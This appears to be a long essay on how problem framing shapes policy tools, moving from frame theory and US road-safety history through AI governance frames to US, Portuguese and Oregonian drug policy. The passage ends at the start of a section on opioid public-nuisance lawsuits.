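# How the framing of AI risk shapes which oversight tools get built

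## What a problem frame is and how it can lead to a tool

A problem frame is a description of a situation that names a cause, a responsible party and a fitting kind of remedy. "Drunk drivers are killing people" and "carmakers sell cars that kill people in ordinary crashes" are two problem frames that can fit the same crash. Scholars of politics and the media use the idea to explain why governments with much the same information choose different remedies.

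In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), the remedies are oversight tools, which are any laws, institutions, tests, reports, inspections or technical mechanisms meant to detect or limit harm from AI. Examples include a government laboratory that checks whether a chatbot can help someone make a poison, a statute that lets injured users sue, and a circuit that reports a computer chip's location. Governments have limited money and attention, so they build only some of these tools. Someone who thinks of AI as a weapon will probably start with a different tool than someone who thinks of it as a badly made consumer good.

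### Naming the problem

In *Framing*, Robert Entman (1993) set out to clarify a concept that researchers in several disciplines had used loosely. He defined framing as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them more salient, or more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. His example is the cold war frame in American news, in which reporters presented a civil war abroad as a problem, attributed it to communist rebels, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression and commended American support for the other side. A frame need not do all four openly, because an audience that accepts the rebels as the cause can usually infer whom to support.

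What a frame omits matters as much as what it includes. Entman notes that before the 1991 Gulf War, American news offered two remedies for Iraqi aggression, either war soon or sanctions first and war probably later. Elites did not argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so journalists did not treat it as news. As a result, few members of the public took it up, and elites felt no pressure to discuss it.

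Of the four jobs, diagnosing the cause does the most to determine who is held responsible. The political scientist Deborah Stone made this argument in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*, a 1989 article that Princeton University Press reprinted in 2022. The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* lists her four kinds of causal story as accidental, intentional, mechanical and inadvertent. In an accidental story, a hurricane or bad luck did the damage and nobody is at fault. In an intentional story, somebody knowingly caused the harm, like a company that chose profit over pollution control. In a mechanical story, a machine or an official following orders carries out somebody else's will. In an inadvertent story, people acted on purpose but didn't intend the harm, and this includes negligence. Much of politics consists of moving a harm from one of these categories to another.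 For example, a flood is considered an accident until someone shows that an engineer skimped on the levee, which makes it negligence and gives the victims someone to sue.

Carol Bacchi works backward from the remedy to the problem. *Introducing the 'What's the Problem Represented to be?' approach* (Bacchi, 2012) starts from the premise that what people propose to do about something reveals what they think needs to change. For example, a policy that offers women training to improve their chances of promotion implies that women lack training. Bias on the promotion panel can then be overlooked without anyone having denied it. The same method can be applied to any AI bill by asking what would have to be wrong with the world for the bill to be the fix.

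One kind of framing is securitisation, which *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, describes as presenting an issue as an existential threat so that exceptional measures seem justified. A speaker with some authority, such as a president or a general, declares that something valuable may not survive and asks for measures outside the ordinary rules, such as secrecy or emergency powers. If the audience does not accept the claim, the speaker has only attempted securitisation. The threat does not have to be real for the speaker to win emergency powers, and a real threat can be handled through ordinary politics instead.

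### The same road deaths under two frames

In the early 1980s, traffic crashes killed more than 50,000 Americans a year, and the best-known culprit was the drunk driver. The sociologist Joseph Gusfield had challenged this focus in *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981). According to Moore's *Making visible the politics and ethics of alcohol policy research* (2017), Gusfield saw research and policy on drink-driving as a "drama of individualism" with a "killer drunk" at its centre. This drama attributes crashes to the motorist's moral failings and leaves social institutions and physical surroundings in the background, such as the licensing of bars in places no bus serves. Gusfield thought this account came from political and ethical choices and was not dictated by objective conditions.

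The policies of the time fit the drama, acting on the driver and leaving the design of cars unchanged. James Jacobs reported in *Smashed!* (The New York Review of Books, 1983) that state legislatures had almost four hundred bills on drunk driving in a single year. The bills provided for mandatory jail terms, stiffer fines, forfeited licences, impounded vehicles and higher drinking ages. President Reagan promised to "get these killers off our roads", and Congress offered grants to states that adopted a prescribed set of punishments.

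Congress had once before accepted a different account of the same deaths. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021), an official Federal Highway Administration history, describes how safety efforts before the 1960s focused on roads and on drivers, whom campaigners liked to call "the nut behind the wheel", and not on vehicles. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which blamed manufacturers. Nader accepted that people drive drunk or look out of the window, but he told a Senate subcommittee in February 1966 that such people, and whoever they hit, should have a "second line of defense", a car that protects them in a crash. Perfect driving was an impossible goal, but the country could control how cars were built.

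That September President Johnson signed two laws that let the federal government set standards for vehicles and roads, and he put a public-health physician, William Haddon, in charge of the new safety agencies. *Motor-Vehicle Safety* (1999), a retrospective from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, describes how Haddon treated a crash as epidemiologists treat an infection, with a host (the person), an agent (the vehicle) and an environment (the road). He looked at each of them before, during and after the collision. This gave him nine places to intervene, and the driver's conduct before the crash was only one of them. Regulators and engineers looked at the others and came up with headrests, energy-absorbing steering wheels, shatter-resistant windscreens, seat belts, guardrails and breakaway signposts.

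Six questions show where the two accounts part, and they can be put to any frame.

| Question | The killer drunk | The unsafe car and road |
|---|---|---|
| Cause: what produces the harm? | A decision to drink and drive | A design that turns a mistake into a death |
| Responsible party: who must answer for it? | The motorist | Carmakers and road builders |
| Protected party: whom should policy protect? | The drunk driver's victims | Everyone in or near a car, bad drivers included |
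| Measure: what do officials count? | Arrests, alcohol-related deaths | Deaths per mile driven |
| Institution: who acts? | Police and courts | A federal safety agency |
| Tool: what do they use? | Breath tests, fines, jail, licence suspension | Seat belts, crash standards, guardrails |

In either column, each answer narrows the next. If the cause is a decision to drink, the responsible party is whoever made that decision, not the carmaker. (Gusfield distinguished causal responsibility from political responsibility, the duty to do something about a problem, but people who are assigned the first tend to be assigned the second too.) With the driver as culprit, policy protects the driver's victims. That is already a choice, because most drunk drivers who harm anyone harm themselves or their own passengers, according to the research that Jacobs reviewed. Officials then want to know how many culprits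 there are, so they count arrests and deaths involving alcohol. Police officers at the roadside are best placed to collect those numbers, and their tools are stopping, testing and arresting people.

None of these steps follows necessarily from the one before. Someone can blame crashes on drinking and still want an engineering fix, such as the device Jacobs mentions that keeps a drunk driver from starting the car. But whoever proposes the device needs a sponsor outside the police and the courts, because they don't design cars.

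The statistics that come out of a problem frame can then reinforce it. In the early 1980s members of Congress, journalists and state commissions kept citing 26,000 "alcohol-related" deaths a year, a figure Jacobs thought had very little evidence behind it. Authorities tested fewer than 30 per cent of drivers in fatal crashes for alcohol. The figure also combined people who had had a drink or two with people who were drunk, rested on the assumption that any driver who had been drinking was to blame, and included 2,000 drunk pedestrians hit by sober drivers. Drunk driving was still obviously dangerous after these corrections. But a count of alcohol-related deaths measures only alcohol's involvement, not how many people a softer steering wheel would have saved, so it gives legislators reasons for more policing and none for better cars.

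The measure that safety engineers favour is also slanted. Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from 18 in 1925 to 1.7 in 1997, a 90 per cent drop that the CDC presented as a triumph of public health. But the same article's figures show that total crash deaths rose from roughly 38,500 in 1960 to 41,967 in 1997. Both statistics are right, because there were more Americans by 1997 and they drove much more. Dividing deaths by miles makes sense to someone who thinks the problem is unsafe cars, but not to someone who thinks it is too much driving.

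Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, expect something like this hardening in AI policy. When they wrote, the field was new enough that people could still choose among framings. They thought it would grow more rigid as public perceptions and the interests of those involved settled, and that early framings could then limit later policy.

The history is less tidy than the two columns of the table. Jacobs expected the campaign against drunk driving to fail, but the CDC later reported that yearly deaths in crashes involving alcohol had fallen by 39 per cent after 1982, and listed tougher laws and stricter enforcement among the possible reasons. The seat belt, the safe-car camp's best-known device, needed the other camp's laws and policing before most people would wear it. About 11 per cent of people wore one in 1981. Use reached 68 per cent by 1997, after states had made belts compulsory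 and police had begun to enforce the rule.

### Frames for AI

Much of the writing on problem frames in AI is about metaphors, which are small frames. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 of them, including "black box", "stochastic parrot" and "the new electricity". He also distinguished five stages at which a metaphor can affect policy.

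A metaphor can influence a technology's development and regulation at five stages, the first of which is invention. In the early 1950s, Soviet ideologues denounced cybernetics as a bourgeois pseudoscience, and the rejection of any analogy between man and machine turned Soviet researchers away from trying to build thinking machines. At the second stage, a metaphor can affect who studies a technology's effects. For example, the comparison of software code with legal text drew lawyers into the study of code. The third stage is the political agenda. Vivid accounts of injuries helped campaigners win bans on blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines, though campaigners against "killer robots" have had less success. At the fourth stage, policymaking, the word "product" suggests that AI fits into existing product-safety rules. The fifth stage is legislatures and courts. Plaintiffs who sued the makers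 of image generators called the models collage tools full of compressed copies, while critics of that analogy proposed an "art inspector" who takes every possible measurement of a picture. Whether training a model breaches copyright may depend on which comparison a judge accepts.

These examples, many of them other scholars' arguments, do not measure how much any one metaphor mattered. Maas cites an experiment on metaphors for crime and concedes that the influence of metaphors is far from absolute. There is even less research on the language of AI safety. *Metaphors for AI*, a survey of mostly 2025 studies on the blog Making Science Public, found no academic analysis of the metaphors in AI safety and security, even ones as common as "guardrails". It does include a remark by Jack Stilgoe that shows what such an analysis might find. Stilgoe was responding to a headline in which the head of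 the AI company Anthropic warned that AI could be on a dangerous path without guardrails, and he asked whether we shouldn't move to a different path.

Four frames come up again and again in AI policy. Picture a chatbot that gives a user correct instructions for making a toxin.

If the case is framed as a security threat, the concern is the user, who may be a terrorist or work for a hostile state. Defence and intelligence agencies deal with such people. The most obvious tool is a test of whether a frontier model can help with weapons or hacking, run by officials with access to secrets. (A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and laws often define it by the computing power used to train it.) The next is an export control, a rule that requires a government licence before sensitive goods, software or knowledge go to foreigners. Maas counts the creation of US Cyber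 Command among the results of an earlier security framing, the American military's description of "cyberspace" as a domain of conflict like land or sea.

When AI is treated as a health problem, one user matters less than the pattern across millions: how many people ask for such things, how many come to harm, and which groups they belong to. Health authorities tend to start by counting, so the natural first tool is incident reporting, a duty or practice of telling an authority or the public when an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. Medicine also offers the model of premarket approval, which lets a firm sell a product only after a regulator has judged evidence of its safety. Drug policy adds harm reduction, which lowers the damage an activity does without requiring the activity to stop.

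A poisoning victim's lawyer would focus on the company and treat the chatbot as a defective product, like a saw without a blade guard. The first tool would then be product liability, the legal duty of makers and sellers to compensate people whom defective products injure. Maas points out that product rules can miss dangers that arise during development, before anything is on sale, and that they deal poorly with damage to fundamental rights that does not look like a consumer's injury.

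The weapon frame resembles the security frame but differs on whose AI is dangerous. In the security frame, the danger is an enemy with AI, so the response is to keep AI from the enemy and stay ahead. The weapon frame treats AI as a danger to everyone, which makes a state's own arsenal part of the problem, but no government will want to limit its arsenal while rivals carry on. That points to arms control, in which states agree to limit weapons or their ingredients, usually with verification, which means checking that the other parties are keeping the agreement. The toxin recipe matters little in this frame, and an inspector would want to count chips instead.

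### Whether the frame comes first

Interests may come before frames rather than follow from them. Nader charged, in Weingroff's account, that the car and insurance industries financed safety groups that concentrated on drivers because this was cheaper than building safer vehicles. Jacobs was not surprised that carmakers welcomed the campaign against drunk driving. On that reading, the industry backed whichever description of road deaths did not blame it. Entman allows for this, since he calls the frame in a news text "really the imprint of power". Bacchi instead studies assumptions that policymakers have never examined, which people can hold without any strategy.

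Existing law can also shape how a problem is framed. Lawyers and judges are comfortable with categories they know, and stretching an old statute by analogy is often easier than writing a new one, as Maas observes. AI may be treated as a "product" mainly because product law already exists. A remedy can also exist before policymakers take up the problem it could address, as the political scientist John Kingdon argued. For example, Ford was selling a car with extra safety features in 1956, ten years before Congress acted on car safety.

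But money and habit did not decide the outcome in 1966. The vehicle safety bill first passed the Senate 76 to 0 and the House 317 to 0, and a trade newspaper announced that the law had stripped the industry of its freedom. The bill succeeded partly because of a blunder by General Motors, which had paid private investigators to look for material that would discredit Nader. The press found out, and Weingroff describes how the televised hearing that followed made Nader's book a bestseller and gave the legislation its momentum.

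For both drugs and AI, people may have settled on a description of the danger and then looked for a tool to match, or someone who already had a tool, a statute or a stake may have chosen the description that suited it. Dates can help show which came first. If the frame changed while the interests and laws stayed the same, and the tool changed too, the frame was probably part of the cause.

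## Narcotics as a crime and as an illness: the United States, Portugal and Oregon

Over about a century, American officials treated addiction first as a private misfortune, then as a crime, and then as both a crime and an illness.

*A Century of American Narcotic Policy* (Courtwright, 1992) estimates that up to 300,000 Americans were addicted to opiates around 1900. Two-thirds of those addicted to medicinal opiates were women, many of whom had begun taking morphine for another illness. The public saw them as neither criminals nor candidates for compulsory treatment. Then doctors grew more careful with morphine, the older patients died, and new users were more often young men who had taken up heroin or cocaine in saloons and slums. Addicts came to have a more sinister image, which Courtwright calls a "critical precondition" for the laws that followed, since repressing sick old women would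 have made no political sense. He doesn't think the image was enough on its own, because Britain and other developed countries adopted milder laws.

The push for a federal law came largely from diplomats. American officials were campaigning for international control of opium, and they feared looking like hypocrites because almost anyone at home could buy it. Hamilton Wright, a delegate to the opium conferences in Shanghai and The Hague, wrote a report for Congress that included stories of drug-inspired rape and estimates, given to two or three decimal places, of addiction among criminals and prostitutes. Courtwright considers the estimates unfounded. Wright also claimed that narcotic use was growing faster than the population, when consumption per head was falling. The historian David Musto, whose account appears in Chestnut Health Systems' *The Early Criminalization of Narcotic Addiction*,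 thought that Wright and his allies had built an international framework that would force Congress to act or be embarrassed. Diplomats were therefore already pressing for a law for foreign-policy reasons while the image of the addict as a criminal was still spreading.

### A tax law that became a ban on prescribing

The Harrison Narcotic Act, which Congress passed in December 1914, was formally a tax law. Politicians and lawyers disagreed about whether the federal government had any police power, and states traditionally regulated doctors. The Act required anyone who imported, made, sold or dispensed drugs derived from opium or coca to register with the government, pay a tax (just $1 a year, according to EBSCO's *Harrison Narcotics Tax Act (1914)*) and keep records for inspectors. An unregistered person caught with narcotics faced up to five years in prison, unless a registered doctor had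 prescribed them "in good faith".

Congress did not specify in the Harrison Act whether doctors could supply addicted patients indefinitely, a practice called maintenance. The New York Academy of Medicine's *"FEAR Narcotic Drugs!" The Passage of the Harrison Act* describes the resulting confusion about whether the Act was mainly a tax or a way of policing doctors.

The Treasury Department enforced the Act, because it was a tax, and its officials decided that prescribing drugs to maintain an addiction was not medical treatment. They prosecuted doctors, pharmacists and patients, and on 3 March 1919 the Supreme Court backed them in two cases. In *United States v. Doremus* it upheld the Act. In *Webb v. United States* it ruled that a doctor could not prescribe to keep an addict "comfortable by maintaining his customary use". Dr Webb was an unsympathetic defendant who had averaged more than 80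 morphine prescriptions a week at 50 cents each. Courtwright thinks a reputable doctor who prescribed small amounts would very likely have won. Six years later the Court unanimously reversed the conviction of such a doctor, an Oregon physician who had prescribed four tablets to an informer.

The Treasury carried on as if *Webb* had settled the matter. The prospect of legal fees and a damaged reputation was enough to make most doctors hesitate, so its agents didn't have to win every case. After the 1919 rulings, 35 municipal clinics opened to sell morphine cheaply to registered patients. They ranged from well run to disreputable. Federal officials used inspections, threats and legal pressure to close them all, and the last, in Shreveport, Louisiana, stopped maintenance treatment on 10 February 1923.

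Hostility to addicts was already widespread in 1914, but Congress did not ban maintenance that year. Treasury officials banned it later, using a vague statute and a narrow ruling. A health department administering the same statute might well have interpreted it differently, so the choice of institution probably mattered as much as the description of the problem.

In 1930 the Treasury's narcotics staff became the Federal Bureau of Narcotics. Its first commissioner, Harry Anslinger, held the post until 1962 and summed up his policy as "get rid of drugs, pushers and users. Period." Congress backed him with mandatory sentences for drug offenses in 1951 and 1956. Under these laws, a court sentenced an epileptic man with an IQ of 69 to two life terms for selling heroin to a 17-year-old who was working as a provocateur.

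Even in these years the Public Health Service ran a hospital for addicts, which it opened in Lexington, Kentucky, in 1935. It had massive gates and intricate locks, and it held prisoners serving their sentences as well as volunteers, who could leave when they liked. Several studies found that at least 90 per cent of the people released soon relapsed. Courtwright thinks Lexington lasted as long as it did because Anslinger could accept any institution that resembled a prison and aimed at abstinence.

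### Methadone during a war on drugs

In 1963 and 1964 the doctors Vincent Dole and Marie Nyswander tried giving addicted patients morphine, but the patients kept asking for more. On methadone, a long-acting synthetic opiate, similar patients turned to work, school and sport. Patients can swallow methadone once a day, so they don't need to inject. It prevents withdrawal, and a high enough dose blocks heroin's euphoria. Dole and Nyswander supposed that addiction had permanently changed the body, so that an addict needed opiates much as a diabetic needs insulin. Critics called this theory speculation and said methadone was just another addiction. When the Bureau of Narcotics sent agents to harass Dole, he suggested that they take him to court, and they declined.

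Richard Nixon used the language of war while making methadone a national programme. On 17 June 1971, in remarks reproduced by Drug Policy Facts, he named drug abuse "public enemy number one" and called for an "all-out offensive". The same day, he created a Special Action Office for Drug Abuse Prevention in *Executive Order 11599* (Nixon, 1971). Its director, Jerome Jaffe, had run the drug programme in Illinois, and Time's *The New Public Enemy No. 1* described him as a leading expert on methadone. Nixon asked Congress for $155 million in new money, about $105 million of it for treatment, according to The Press' *Campaign against drugs* (1971).

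The budget looked much less warlike than the speech. Goldberg and DeLong's *Federal Expenditures on Drug-Abuse Control* put total federal drug spending for fiscal 1972 at about $418 million. The four main enforcement agencies were to get $116 million of that, or 28 per cent. Funding for one community treatment programme grew from $3.1 million to $76.8 million in two years. By October 1973 about 80,000 people were taking methadone in federal and other programmes.

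Courtwright reports that Nixon's staff expected methadone to reduce crime by addicts in time for the 1972 election. They had not been persuaded that addicts were ill. Jaffe later wondered whether they had picked him to lend academic credibility to a conclusion they had already reached. The case counts against the view that a frame dictates its tool, because fear of crime led the administration to fund a medical treatment.

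Suspicion of methadone influenced how clinics could use it. Federal regulators set rules for doses, length of treatment and security, and required vault locks that could withstand "radiological attack" for twenty man-hours. Neighbours also objected to the clinics. Robert Newman, who ran New York City's expansion, said the first twenty clinics opened easily and the next twenty were hard, and that he knew of perhaps one new clinic in the city after 1975.

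The two approaches also produced separate statistics, and Nixon cited both sets in his March 1973 *State of the Union Message to the Congress on Law Enforcement* (The American Presidency Project). For policing, he reported that federal task forces were arresting 550 "pushers" a month and that worldwide seizures had almost tripled in a year. For treatment, he reported that federally funded programmes had grown from 16 to 400, with room for 100,000 addicts a year, and that deaths from narcotics had fallen by about 6 per cent.

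| Question | Addiction as a crime | Addiction as an illness |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | People who choose to sell and use drugs | A dependence that willpower rarely ends |
| Responsible party | Dealers and users | Health services, for providing care |
| Protected party | People who don't use drugs, especially the young | Drug users and anyone they might infect |
| Measure | Arrests, convictions, pounds seized | Treatment places, infections, deaths |
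| Institution | Narcotics police and courts | Clinics and health departments |
| Tool | Prison sentences, seizures | Methadone, clean needles |

Some of these numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what the agency was trying to do. Arrests per federal narcotics agent fell from 6.5 in fiscal 1969 to 3.8 in 1971. Goldberg and DeLong attribute the drop to the agency's promise to pursue major traffickers instead of street dealers, since those cases take longer. Nixon was proud that the average price of a heroin "fix" on the East Coast had risen from $4.31 to $9.88, which he said drove addicts into treatment. The increase could also have driven them to steal more, and Courtwright adds that high prices attract new and more ruthless traffickers.

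### Schedules and mandatory sentences

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 replaced the Harrison Act's tax with five schedules, which sort drugs by their potential for abuse, their accepted medical use in the United States, and their safety or tendency to cause dependence. Schedule I is for drugs with a high potential for abuse, no currently accepted medical use and no accepted safety even under a doctor's supervision. Congress itself put heroin, LSD and marijuana there. Schedule II drugs, which include morphine, methadone, cocaine and fentanyl, also have a high potential for abuse but have a medical use. The rules loosen from Schedule II to Schedule V. Alcohol and tobacco are exempt, regardless of their potential for abuse.

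Moving a drug between schedules involves both police and health officials. The attorney general delegates this power to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), a police agency. Before it can add, move or remove a drug by the ordinary route, the DEA must ask the health department for a scientific and medical evaluation. The statute lists eight factors to consider, including the drug's pharmacology, the pattern of abuse and the risk to public health. The DEA must accept the health department's scientific and medical findings, and it can't control a drug that the department recommends leaving uncontrolled. Otherwise the DEA makes the final decision. In an emergency, it can temporarily place a new drug in Schedule I without waiting for the full evaluation.

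Doctors cannot prescribe a Schedule I drug. Scientists can study one, but they need a special DEA registration, official review of their research plan, secure storage and a lawful supply, which the DEA limits with production quotas. These requirements make it slow and expensive to collect evidence of medical use, which is the evidence needed to move a drug out of Schedule I. Campaigners petitioned to move marijuana in 1972. The DEA's administrative law judge recommended the move in 1988, but the head of the agency rejected it the following year.

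The same package of laws in 1970 repealed most of the mandatory sentences from the 1950s, but by 1973 Nixon was asking for new ones. Congress brought mandatory sentences back in October 1986, four months after cocaine killed the college basketball star Len Bias and amid alarm over crack, a cheap smokable form of the drug. President Reagan promised "Pearl Harbor for the drug traffickers". That year's Anti-Drug Abuse Act set a minimum of five years in prison for dealing in five grams of crack or 500 grams of powder cocaine. It also authorised $1.7 billion in extra spending, mostly for enforcement and drug education. Courtwright cites a 1987 estimate that only about 7 per cent of the roughly 2.5 million Americans with a serious drug problem were in treatment.

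### Needle exchange

AIDS gave health officials a reason to help people who were still using drugs. By mid-1987 drug users made up a third of New York City's 10,000 AIDS cases, mainly because they shared needles. Jail did nothing for those who were still injecting, and methadone reached only the people who wanted treatment.

Harm reduction doesn't depend on people giving up drugs. It can include methadone, naloxone (which reverses an opioid overdose), and supervised injection rooms. The plainest example is needle exchange, in which drug users trade used needles for sterile ones. They don't have to promise anything, though staff can direct anyone interested to treatment.

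The evidence on needle exchanges and HIV is fairly good, though it doesn't come from randomised trials of whole cities. Susan Hurley and two colleagues compared 81 cities in *The Lancet* in 1997. The share of injecting drug users with HIV rose by an average of 5.9 per cent a year in the 52 cities without needle exchanges, and fell by 5.8 per cent a year in the 29 cities with them. Cities with exchanges may also have taken other measures against HIV, so the whole difference can't be credited to the exchanges. The usual objection is that free needles encourage drug use, but according to an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, there is no known evidence that exchanges increase the number of addicts, except perhaps by keeping addicts alive.

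Congress banned federal funding for needle exchange in 1988, unless health officials found that it reduced HIV and did not encourage drug use. In 1998 the health secretary, Donna Shalala, announced both findings, but the Clinton administration still refused to release any money. Congress lifted the ban in 2009 and restored it in 2011. Since the end of 2015 it has let federal money pay for staff and other running costs, but generally not for the needles. Many opponents thought that handing out needles condoned a crime, and evidence that it reduced infections did not address that objection.

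### Portugal's panels

In 2000 Portugal had the second-highest rate of problem heroin use in Europe, HIV was spreading quickly among people who injected, and the prisons were full of drug offenders. That year parliament passed a law, effective in 2001, that kept drug use illegal but made it an administrative offence, like a parking violation, if the user had no more than an average person would consume in ten days. Dealing remained a crime. The ten-day limit was one gram for heroin and two for cocaine, according to SDG16+'s *Portugal decriminalized the possession and consumption of illicit substances*.

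Portuguese police still stop people with drugs and confiscate the drugs, but they send users to a Commission for the Dissuasion of Drug Addiction. These commissions are local panels of legal, health and social-work professionals that can impose a fine or community service (Transform, *Drug decriminalisation in Portugal*, 2021). They answer to the health ministry. A panel can also suspend a case and refer the person to treatment. Treatment is voluntary, but attending the panel is compulsory. *20 years of Portuguese drug policy* (Rêgo, Oliveira and colleagues, 2021) finds this contradictory, since consent is central to health care and the panels exist to process offences. Of the panels' 8,150 decisions in 2019, 80 per cent suspended the case and 19 per cent imposed a penalty.

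Most of the users who came before the panels were not the people lawmakers had worried about. In 2019 the panels classified 90 per cent of users as non-dependent, and 83 per cent were there for cannabis, which people often smoke outdoors where police can see them. Users with a heroin problem needed treatment, which Portugal also expanded. The number of people in drug treatment rose from 23,654 in 1998 to 38,532 in 2008, according to Caitlin Hughes and Alex Stevens's 2010 evaluation of the reform. The Drug Policy Alliance (2015), which campaigns for decriminalisation, gives much of the credit for Portugal's results to this expansion, along with sterile syringes and easily available methadone.

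UNSW's *Was decriminalisation effective in Portugal* (2024) lists fewer drug-related deaths, less problem drug use, lower rates of HIV and hepatitis C, and less crowded prisons after Portugal's reform, and notes that these improvements took several years. Hughes and Stevens reported that new HIV cases among drug users fell from 907 in 2000 to 267 in 2008. Citywide's *Decriminalisation and public health* warns against attributing the changes to decriminalisation alone, because there is little data from before 2001 and the reforms arrived as a package. The reform does at least show that a country could stop prosecuting most drug users without the explosion in drug use that opponents had predicted.

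Parliament had set a ten-day limit but no penalty for users who went over it, so someone with a lot of cocaine but no intention to sell might face nothing, while someone with a little faced a panel. In 2008 the Supreme Court restored the crime of drug use above the limit, with up to a year in prison. By 2019 drug use accounted for 42 per cent of Portugal's 1,883 drug convictions, or about 790 people. Rêgo and colleagues think the judges went beyond interpreting the law, though the Constitutional Court let the ruling stand.

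The health side was incomplete too. A 2001 decree provided for drug-checking services and supervised consumption rooms, but Rêgo and colleagues found both still on standby nearly twenty years later. Prisons still had no needle programmes. Funding was a recurrent worry. In a preface to *Drug Policy in Portugal* (2012), the Global Commission on Drug Policy warned that the country's financial crisis was endangering key parts of the system.

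### Oregon's Measure 110

Oregon voters approved Measure 110, the first state law to decriminalise possession of all drugs for personal use, in November 2020. Its limits of under one gram of heroin and under two grams of cocaine were almost identical to Portugal's. The measure also promised millions of dollars for treatment, housing and harm reduction. From 1 February 2021, a police officer who found someone with a small amount of heroin wrote a $100 ticket, and the person could get the fine waived by calling a hotline for a health screening.

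State auditors found that the hotline took only 119 calls in its first 15 months, at a cost of roughly $7,000 each. Oregon had no equivalent of Portugal's panels, so nobody with a ticket had to meet a social worker or a doctor. Even callers who wanted treatment might have struggled to get it, because the Oregon Health Authority did not pay out most of the money for services until after August 2022, 18 months after the penalties ended (Zoorob, Park and colleagues, 2024, *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon*).

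Oregon's fatal overdose rate rose by about 50 per cent in 2021. Police complained that they could no longer do much about public drug use. In March 2024 the legislature made possession a crime again, starting that September.

Whether a study finds that Measure 110 caused the deaths depends mostly on how it treats fentanyl, a synthetic opioid far stronger than heroin. Illicit fentanyl had spread across the country from east to west since about 2013 and reached Oregon late. If it arrived at the same time as the measure, a simple comparison with other states could wrongly attribute fentanyl deaths to the measure.

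Noah Spencer compared Oregon's unintentional overdose deaths with those of other states through the end of 2021, and concluded that the measure had caused 182 additional deaths that year, a rise of 23 per cent. According to Zoorob and colleagues, this study did not mention fentanyl. Spruha Joshi and colleagues also counted intentional deaths, covered roughly the measure's first year, and detected no change they could attribute to it. They used fentanyl seizures only from 2018 and 2019, to check how well their model fitted, and so did not account for later seizures.

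Zoorob and colleagues measured fentanyl's spread by its share of the drug samples that police sent to forensic laboratories. They looked for the half-year in which the share jumped most sharply in each state. In New England the first jumps came in late 2014. Washington State's came in late 2020 and Oregon's in the following half-year, exactly when Measure 110 took effect. They then estimated how many people would have died in Oregon without the measure, using trends there and in 48 other states from 2008 to 2022. (They left out Washington, which had its own brief decriminalisation in 2021.)

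Without fentanyl in the model, Oregon had 1.83 more deaths per 100,000 people in each half-year than expected, or about 310 extra deaths over two years. With fentanyl in the model, the estimate became 0.51 fewer deaths per 100,000, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error for the two-year total ran from 289 fewer deaths to 117 more. Zoorob and colleagues also reran Spencer's method with fentanyl added, and the effect shrank from 0.25 to 0.09 and was no longer significant.

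This is strong evidence that Measure 110 didn't cause most of the increase, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect in either direction. Police samples are also an imperfect measure of what people take. If officers stopped seizing small amounts after decriminalisation, the samples may have come from a different mix of cases, which could have changed Oregon's fentanyl share.

The measure could also have brought fentanyl into Oregon. In the Cato Institute article, a writer who wants drugs fully legal argues similarly that removing penalties for buyers but not sellers may enlarge a violent market with contaminated products, and may attract users from states that still arrest them. Zoorob and colleagues reply that fentanyl surged in all four of Oregon's neighbours in the same period. Washington made possession a crime again in July 2021, and its deaths then rose faster. Washington's experience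 gives Oregon's legislators little reason to expect fewer deaths from doing the same.

None of the studies can show whether Measure 110 would have worked as voters approved it. Most of the data come from the 18 months after the penalties ended and before most of the money arrived, so they test decriminalisation by itself. Oregon adopted the description of addiction as an illness and changed its criminal law to match on a single day, but getting staff, buildings and contracts for clinics took much longer. Portugal had tens of thousands of people in treatment before its law changed, and it set up the panels to go with the law. It also didn't face fentanyl, so better institutions can't explain the whole difference between the two places.

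Federal policy has a similar gap. In 2024, the White House's *FY 2025 Budget Highlights* named harm reduction among the priorities for a $44.5 billion drug budget. The Trump administration's 2026 strategy combines an attack on supply with a "public health effort to reduce demand and consumption", according to *White House Releases 2026 National Drug Control Strategy* (Martinez-Ruckman, 2026). Vital City's *The Drug War Without Cops* puts prevention's share of federal drug-control money at only about 6 per cent. The administration's 2027 budget request would cut more than $222 million from prevention programmes at the federal agency for addiction and mental health, according to *Funding the 2026 National Drug Control Strategy* (2026) by the Global Health Advocacy Incubator, which lobbies for that spending. The request would also cut the White House drug policy office, which wrote the strategy,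 by 95 per cent.

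## The opioid epidemic: lawsuits against drug makers and fentanyl as a weapon

Opioid overdoses have killed more than 900,000 Americans since 1999, according to WTOP's *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma's settlement by the numbers* (2026). Prescription painkillers caused most of the early deaths. The best known of these drugs was OxyContin, which Purdue Pharma began selling in 1996. Heroin came next, and then illicit fentanyl, which has been the deadliest of the three.

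Local governments blamed drug companies for the opioid epidemic and sued them. President Trump blamed cartels and classified fentanyl as a weapon of mass destruction. Health officials handed out a nasal spray that restarts breathing after an overdose. All three responses are under way.

| Question | A wrong by companies | A weapon | A health problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Misleading marketing and careless supply of pills | Cartels that make and smuggle fentanyl | Addiction, and street drugs of unpredictable strength |
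| Responsible party | Drug makers, distributors, pharmacies | Traffickers and their financiers | Health services, for providing care |
| Protected party | Communities that bear the costs | The nation | People who use drugs |
| Measure | Pills shipped, dollars recovered | Lethal doses, prosecutions | Overdose deaths, people in treatment |
| Institution | State attorneys general, courts | Justice and Homeland Security departments, the military | Health departments, clinics |
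| Tool | Settlements, limits on pharmacy orders | Long sentences, frozen assets, military help | Naloxone, drug testing, treatment |

### Pills as a public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole public. In *State of Oklahoma ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021), the Oklahoma Supreme Court traced the idea to twelfth-century England, where the king could take action against anyone who blocked a road or a river. The offender had to stop or pay to clear the obstruction, a remedy called abatement. Oklahoma judges had since applied the idea to leaking oil, a house with forty cats, quarry dust and overgrown hedges.

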